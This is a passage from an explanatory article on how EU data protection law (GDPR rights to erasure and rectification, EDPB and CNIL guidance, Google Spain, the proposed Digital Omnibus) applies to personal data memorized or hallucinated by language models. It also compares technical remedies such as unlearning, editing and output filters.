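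Web search works better against hallucination. The system finds pages about the person, and the model bases its answer on them. If a page is wrong, its publisher can correct it, and later answers can follow the correction. This suits a public figure such as Schrems, but not a private person about whom no reliable page exists. Web search also leaves memorized data in the weights and adds new places where personal data can survive. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment on assistants that store past conversations. After the original records were deleted, some planted strings could still be recovered from summaries. The leakage fell to zero only when the summaries were also deleted or blanked out.

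A company can also leave a person out of the next training run, as OpenAI has promised to do for some people. This has the effect of full retraining at almost no extra cost, since the company would have trained a new model anyway. But the person has to wait for the new model, and the company has to find every relevant page. Shrishak suggests combining regular replacement of models with differential privacy, a training method that sets a mathematical limit on how much any single record can affect the weights. The limit is never zero, so differential privacy reduces memorization but doesn't rule it out.

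None of these measures reaches someone who has downloaded a model's weights. A filter runs on the provider's servers, and a person who runs the model on their own computer can leave it out. Unlearning and editing don't help much either, because a corrected version does not replace the copies already in circulation. Meta's Llama models alone have been downloaded more than a billion times. Graßhoff and colleagues suggest that developers could send out corrected weights like software updates, but the files are very large and nobody can force users to install them. Publishing a corrected version can even do harm, because comparing the two versions sometimes reveals what the developer removed. When a company has made data public, Article 17(2) requires it to take reasonable steps to inform other controllers of an erasure request, but Graßhoff and colleagues find no comparable duty for corrections.

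| Method | Memorized fact | Hallucinated fact |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Removes its source | Little help; the model may guess again |
| Sharding (SISA) | Removes its source, but weakens a language model | Little help |
| Approximate unlearning | Suppresses it; it may reappear | No clear target, but the model can learn to say "I don't know" |
| Model editing | Replaces it, perhaps leaving traces | Can supply the right fact, with side effects |
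| Output filter | Hides it on the provider's own service | Hides it, often along with true facts and namesakes |
| Web lookup | Leaves it in the weights | Helps where a reliable page exists |
| Exclusion from the next training run | Keeps it out of later models if the company finds every copy | Little help |

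## Does the law reach the weights, and would it accept blocking instead of deletion?

The legal status of a model's weights partly determines whether an output filter is enough. The rights to rectification and erasure apply only to personal data, so if a model contains none, Anna Keller can demand changes to its answers but not to the model itself.

### Do the weights contain personal data?

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a 2024 discussion paper that a language model's weights do not contain personal data. The authority said the model stores fragments of words and the statistical relations between them, and neither identifies anyone. Denmark's authority holds the same view, according to Lokke Moerel, a law professor at Tilburg University who writes for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. If they are right, people could exercise their rights over a chatbot's output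 but not over the model, and unlawful training would not make it unlawful to use the model. A filter could also be a complete answer to a request, because personal data would appear only outside the weights.

The EDPB took a different position in December 2024, in an opinion that Ireland's DPC had requested. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that personal data from the training text may remain "absorbed" in the weights even if nobody designed the model to give them out. National authorities must therefore examine each model. The opinion is guidance that authorities should take into account, but it does not bind courts.

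According to the EDPB, a model can never count as anonymous if it is designed to provide personal data about people in its training set, such as one fine-tuned to imitate somebody's voice, or to reply with such data when asked about a specific person. A chatbot that answers questions about politicians arguably fits the second description, though the EDPB does not mention ChatGPT here.

For every other model, an authority has to estimate two likelihoods:

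1. that someone could extract personal data about people in the training text directly from the weights;
2. that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident.

Both must be "insignificant" for each of those people, taking into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The authority looks at how distinctive the training data are, who has access to the model, what further information would identify someone, and how much that information would cost to get. A model that anyone can download may need tougher testing than one that only a company's employees can use.

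The developer has to supply evidence that the model is anonymous. The EDPB expects documents on how the developer chose its sources, what personal data it removed before training, and whether it used techniques such as differential privacy. It also expects audits and the results of simulated attacks, though resisting known attacks does not prove that a model would resist others. An output filter can make queries less likely to reveal personal data, but it does not make direct extraction from the model less likely, since anyone who has the weights can bypass the filter. If the evidence does not convince the data protection authority, the authority can find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

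If a developer passes the test, the result is roughly the same as under Hamburg's view. The GDPR no longer applies to running the model, even if the training was unlawful, as long as running it involves no personal data.

The memorization experiments fit the EDPB's position better than Hamburg's. As the EDPB points out, encoded information can still relate to a person. Hamburg is right that no weight holds Keller's date of birth, but no single byte of a compressed photograph shows a face either. The models that reproduced frequently repeated Enron email addresses would clearly fail a test that must be met for every person, and the developer of a newer model has the burden of proving that it does better.

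Hamburg's argument is stronger for facts that appeared only once in the training data, because the same experiments rarely recovered them. Some memorized text would also take so many attempts to extract that nobody is reasonably likely to try, so it would not count under the EDPB's test. Well-memorized data about one celebrity is enough to make a model non-anonymous, but the EDPB does not explain what follows for Keller if nobody could realistically extract her own date. The most sensible reading is that she can claim erasure only of data about her that someone could obtain.

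The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has since held in *EDPS v SRB* (2025) that data with the names replaced by codes are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who cannot identify anyone from them. In July 2026 the EDPB adopted guidelines on anonymization that take this judgment into account, as Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, reports in *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026). The judgment probably helps AI developers less than it might seem, because a user who types Keller's full name into a chatbot has already identified her.

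If an authority finds that a company trained a model unlawfully, it can impose a fine, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the company to erase the unlawful part of the training data. If that is impossible, it can order the deletion of the whole dataset or of the model itself. The EDPB says these orders must be proportionate, which depends on the risk to the people concerned, the gravity of the violation, the amount of personal data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. An authority may also consider whether retraining would solve the problem.

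### Is an invented statement personal data?

In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an exam script, the Court of Justice held that "any information" in the definition of personal data includes opinions and assessments. In its complaint about a chatbot's invented claim that Holmen had been convicted of murder, noyb assumes that the definition also covers such false statements.

Meyerdierks and Jansen (2026), in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, think that lawyers turn to accuracy too quickly, before asking whether a hallucination is personal data at all. In their view, that depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. The answer about Holmen would most likely count as factual because it read like a news report.

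The distinction is useful when a user asks for a comic story in which a real minister robs a bank, since anyone who knows about the request would know the robbery is invented. But someone who later sees the story without the request might take it for fact. The GDPR's definition of personal data also has no exception for fiction. A deepfake video is also invented, yet the EDPB counts deepfakes among the ways generative AI can affect data subjects. It may be simpler to accept that the bank robbery is personal data and ask whether it is inaccurate.

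Accuracy depends on the purpose of the processing. In *Nowak*, the court held that a candidate cannot use the right to rectification to correct wrong answers after the exam, because the script is supposed to show what the candidate knew. By the same reasoning, the robbery in the comic story is not an error, because nobody processes the story to inform readers about the minister.

OpenAI argued in Italy that it never presented ChatGPT as a source of accurate information. That defence would extend the same reasoning to ordinary answers, so a wrong birthday would not be inaccurate if the purpose is only to produce plausible text. But unlike the exam script, which is a true record of what the candidate wrote, the murder story is not a true record of anything about Holmen. A company also cannot settle the purpose just by describing it, and the EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce did not accept a disclaimer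 as enough.

The EDPB went further in July 2026. Under its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), developers should consider the result of training and minimize the risk of incorrect output. If they expect a model to output personal data once it is on the market, that output has to comply with the accuracy principle. This supports noyb on the main point, but not its demand that an inaccurate system generate no data about people. The guidelines are still a draft, on which the EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026.

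### Would a filter count as erasure?

The GDPR does not define erasure. Its definition of processing lists "erasure or destruction", which suggests that erasure can be less than destruction. But the Court of Justice treated the two as equivalent in *Nowak* when it discussed the erasure of exam scripts.

The EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026) is the fullest recent account of how authorities apply the right to erasure. It covers investigations by 32 authorities, to which 764 organizations responded. Trained models are not among the seven recurring problems it identifies, but some of its findings are relevant by analogy. Some organizations deleted a customer's account but kept the data in their internal systems, and thought they had complied. Others masked part of the data. The EDPB accepts neither practice as erasure. A filter looks much like these practices, since it hides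 the data from the user while the company still has them.

The report is more lenient about backups, which helps AI companies. An organization may have good reasons not to change a backup, but it should keep track of erasure requests and apply them, as far as possible, if it restores the data. A company that cannot edit its weights could likewise keep a list of requests and apply it to the next training run. The comparison is imperfect because a backup normally sits unused, whereas a model is in constant use.

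Under the GDPR's wording, cost is a weak reason to refuse rectification or erasure. Unlike Article 19, Articles 16 and 17(1) contain no exception for disproportionate effort. Proportionality limits what an authority may order, but not necessarily what Keller is entitled to.

France's CNIL is more pragmatic. Its 2025 recommendations accept that cost, technical impossibility or practical difficulty can sometimes justify refusing a request. Where the right does apply to a model, CNIL prefers retraining if that is proportionate. Otherwise, it can accept output filters if the company shows they are effective and robust. It also suggests that people give the company an exact copy of the content they object to, so that the company can search for it in its training data. Moerel doubts this will work, because a document rarely keeps its original form in a training set, so a failed search does not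 show that the company never used it.

The EDPB has not gone as far as CNIL for ordinary personal data. Its 2024 opinion mentions output filters and unlearning, but mainly as extra safeguards that can help a company justify processing based on its legitimate interests. It warns against confusing them with measures the law already requires. A company therefore can't cite the opinion as proof that a filter satisfies Article 17.

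The 2026 draft guidelines are more specific, but only about special categories of data (such as health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation) that a developer collects unintentionally. The developer must try to keep such data out of the training text, delete any it finds, test the model and install output filters. If the model still reveals such data, the developer must act at once, for instance by strengthening the filter or restricting certain prompts. In the longer term, it should consider unlearning. Current unlearning methods cannot guarantee deletion, but the EDPB adds that unlearning may become an alternative to filters and retraining if it one day can.

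The Data Protection Commission (DPC), which handles both noyb complaints against OpenAI, has published less on this point. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) covers five years of voluntary talks with companies, mostly before they launched AI products. It has chapters on the right to object and on collecting less data, but none on erasure, rectification or accuracy.

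### The analogy with search engines

The best legal argument for filters comes from *Google Spain* (2014). Mario Costeja González had complained that a search for his name led to newspaper notices from 1998 about the auction of his property to pay debts. The Court of Justice held that Google could be required to remove the links from the results for his name, even if the newspaper was allowed to keep the notices online.

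In *GC and Others* (2019), the court applied similar reasoning to sensitive data. The ban on processing such data applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", so the operator must check a result when the person concerned asks, rather than screen the whole web in advance. The EDPB's draft guidelines apply this standard to AI training, but only if the processing is sufficiently similar to a search engine's and the sensitive data are incidental.

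Moerel would apply it more widely. She argues that an AI company, like a search engine, uses material that others have already published, so people should direct their requests at the output. In her view, rights over training data give people little protection, because removing a page may not change the output of even the next model. She adds that these rights distract people from requests that would work. For private individuals, she wants companies to anonymize the data before training, as far as they can without making the text useless. For public figures, she would leave the training text alone and rely on requests to block particular outputs.

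Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) objects to the analogy because the court's flexibility was justified by a search engine's ability to remove one person's link. An AI company cannot remove one person's data from a trained model and can only filter the answers. When Google removes a link, the notice stays on the server of the newspaper, which is responsible for it, whereas OpenAI's filter leaves whatever the model has memorized in OpenAI's own weights. OpenAI also chose the training text and can train a new model, so its "powers and capabilities" are greater than those of a company that only links to other people's pages.

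The analogy is stronger on freedom of information. If ChatGPT stops answering questions about a politician's old debts, anyone can still read the newspaper articles online. That makes blocking easier to justify than deleting the articles, provided the filter doesn't also block answers about other people with the same name.

The comparison fails for hallucinations, which strengthens the case for filters. No newspaper ever reported that Holmen was convicted of murder, so there is no source to correct. Apart from saved conversations, the claim exists only when the model generates it. A filter that reliably stops this gives Holmen most of what erasure could, although it leaves the weights unchanged. A filter is harder to defend as a permanent answer when the weights contain a real address or diagnosis that someone could extract.

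### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would write a limited version of this compromise into the GDPR. Article 9 bans the processing of special categories of data unless an exception applies. The proposal adds an exception for developing and operating AI, subject to conditions in a new Article 9(5). Under the wording reproduced in the Council of European Dentists' *Digital Omnibus on GDPR*, a company would have to take measures to avoid collecting such data and remove any it still finds in its training data or model. If removal would take disproportionate effort, the company would instead have to prevent the data from being "used to produce outputs" or disclosed to others.

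The main example of disproportionate effort in an explanatory recital is removing memorized data when that would require re-engineering the model. With current techniques, that would cover most memorization by large models. The exception does not apply to companies that need sensitive data for their purpose. According to a note by the presidency of the Council of the EU, it covers only data that remain even though the company did not aim to process them.

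The dentists' association fears that companies will always call retraining an unreasonable burden, which would leave health data in commercial models for good. It also doubts that companies can guarantee a particular piece of data plays no part in an answer. Latvia, in comments to the Council of the EU, objected to an exception for one technology in a law meant to be technologically neutral. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, asked for a clearer definition of the exception's scope, according to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

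The proposed Article 9(5) would not help with the examples in this dispute so far. Keller's and Schrems's birthdays are not special categories of data, and neither is Holmen's invented conviction, because criminal convictions fall under a separate article. The proposal does not amend Articles 16 and 17, but it would indirectly affect erasure. Unlawful processing is one of the six grounds for erasure, and the new exception would make some processing of sensitive data lawful.

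Lawyers could also draw opposite conclusions from it about ordinary data. A company could argue that if blocking is enough for a medical diagnosis, it must also be enough for a birthday. Keller could reply that lawmakers allowed blocking in one defined situation and kept the duty to erase everywhere else.

On 21 October 2026 the Council agreed a negotiating position that kept the GDPR's current definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Commission wanted to specify that information is not personal data for a company that cannot itself identify the person, which would have given developers another argument that their weights contain no personal data.

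The Council also supports a new article (88bis in its text) on using legitimate interests as a legal basis for developing and operating AI. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, notes that many companies already do this, but its legality is disputed and the article would settle the question. People would keep a right to object, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

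The strength of the right to object matters because a successful objection is a ground for erasure. The Commission proposed an "unconditional" right, but according to noyb's *AI* (2026), the Council's text refers to the existing Article 21, which lets a company refuse if it shows compelling grounds. noyb concludes that the text contains no real safeguards and would put AI companies' profits above people's rights. Schrems calls it "a digital expropriation of Europeans". noyb also claims that processing for AI would become lawful automatically. This is harder to assess, because legitimate interests normally have to be balanced against those of the people concerned, and how much of that balancing survives will depend on the final wording.

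The Council presents its position as simplification. Irish minister Helen McEntee promised a simpler rulebook while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The changes are not yet law. The European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027 and must do so before it can negotiate the final text with the Council and the Commission.
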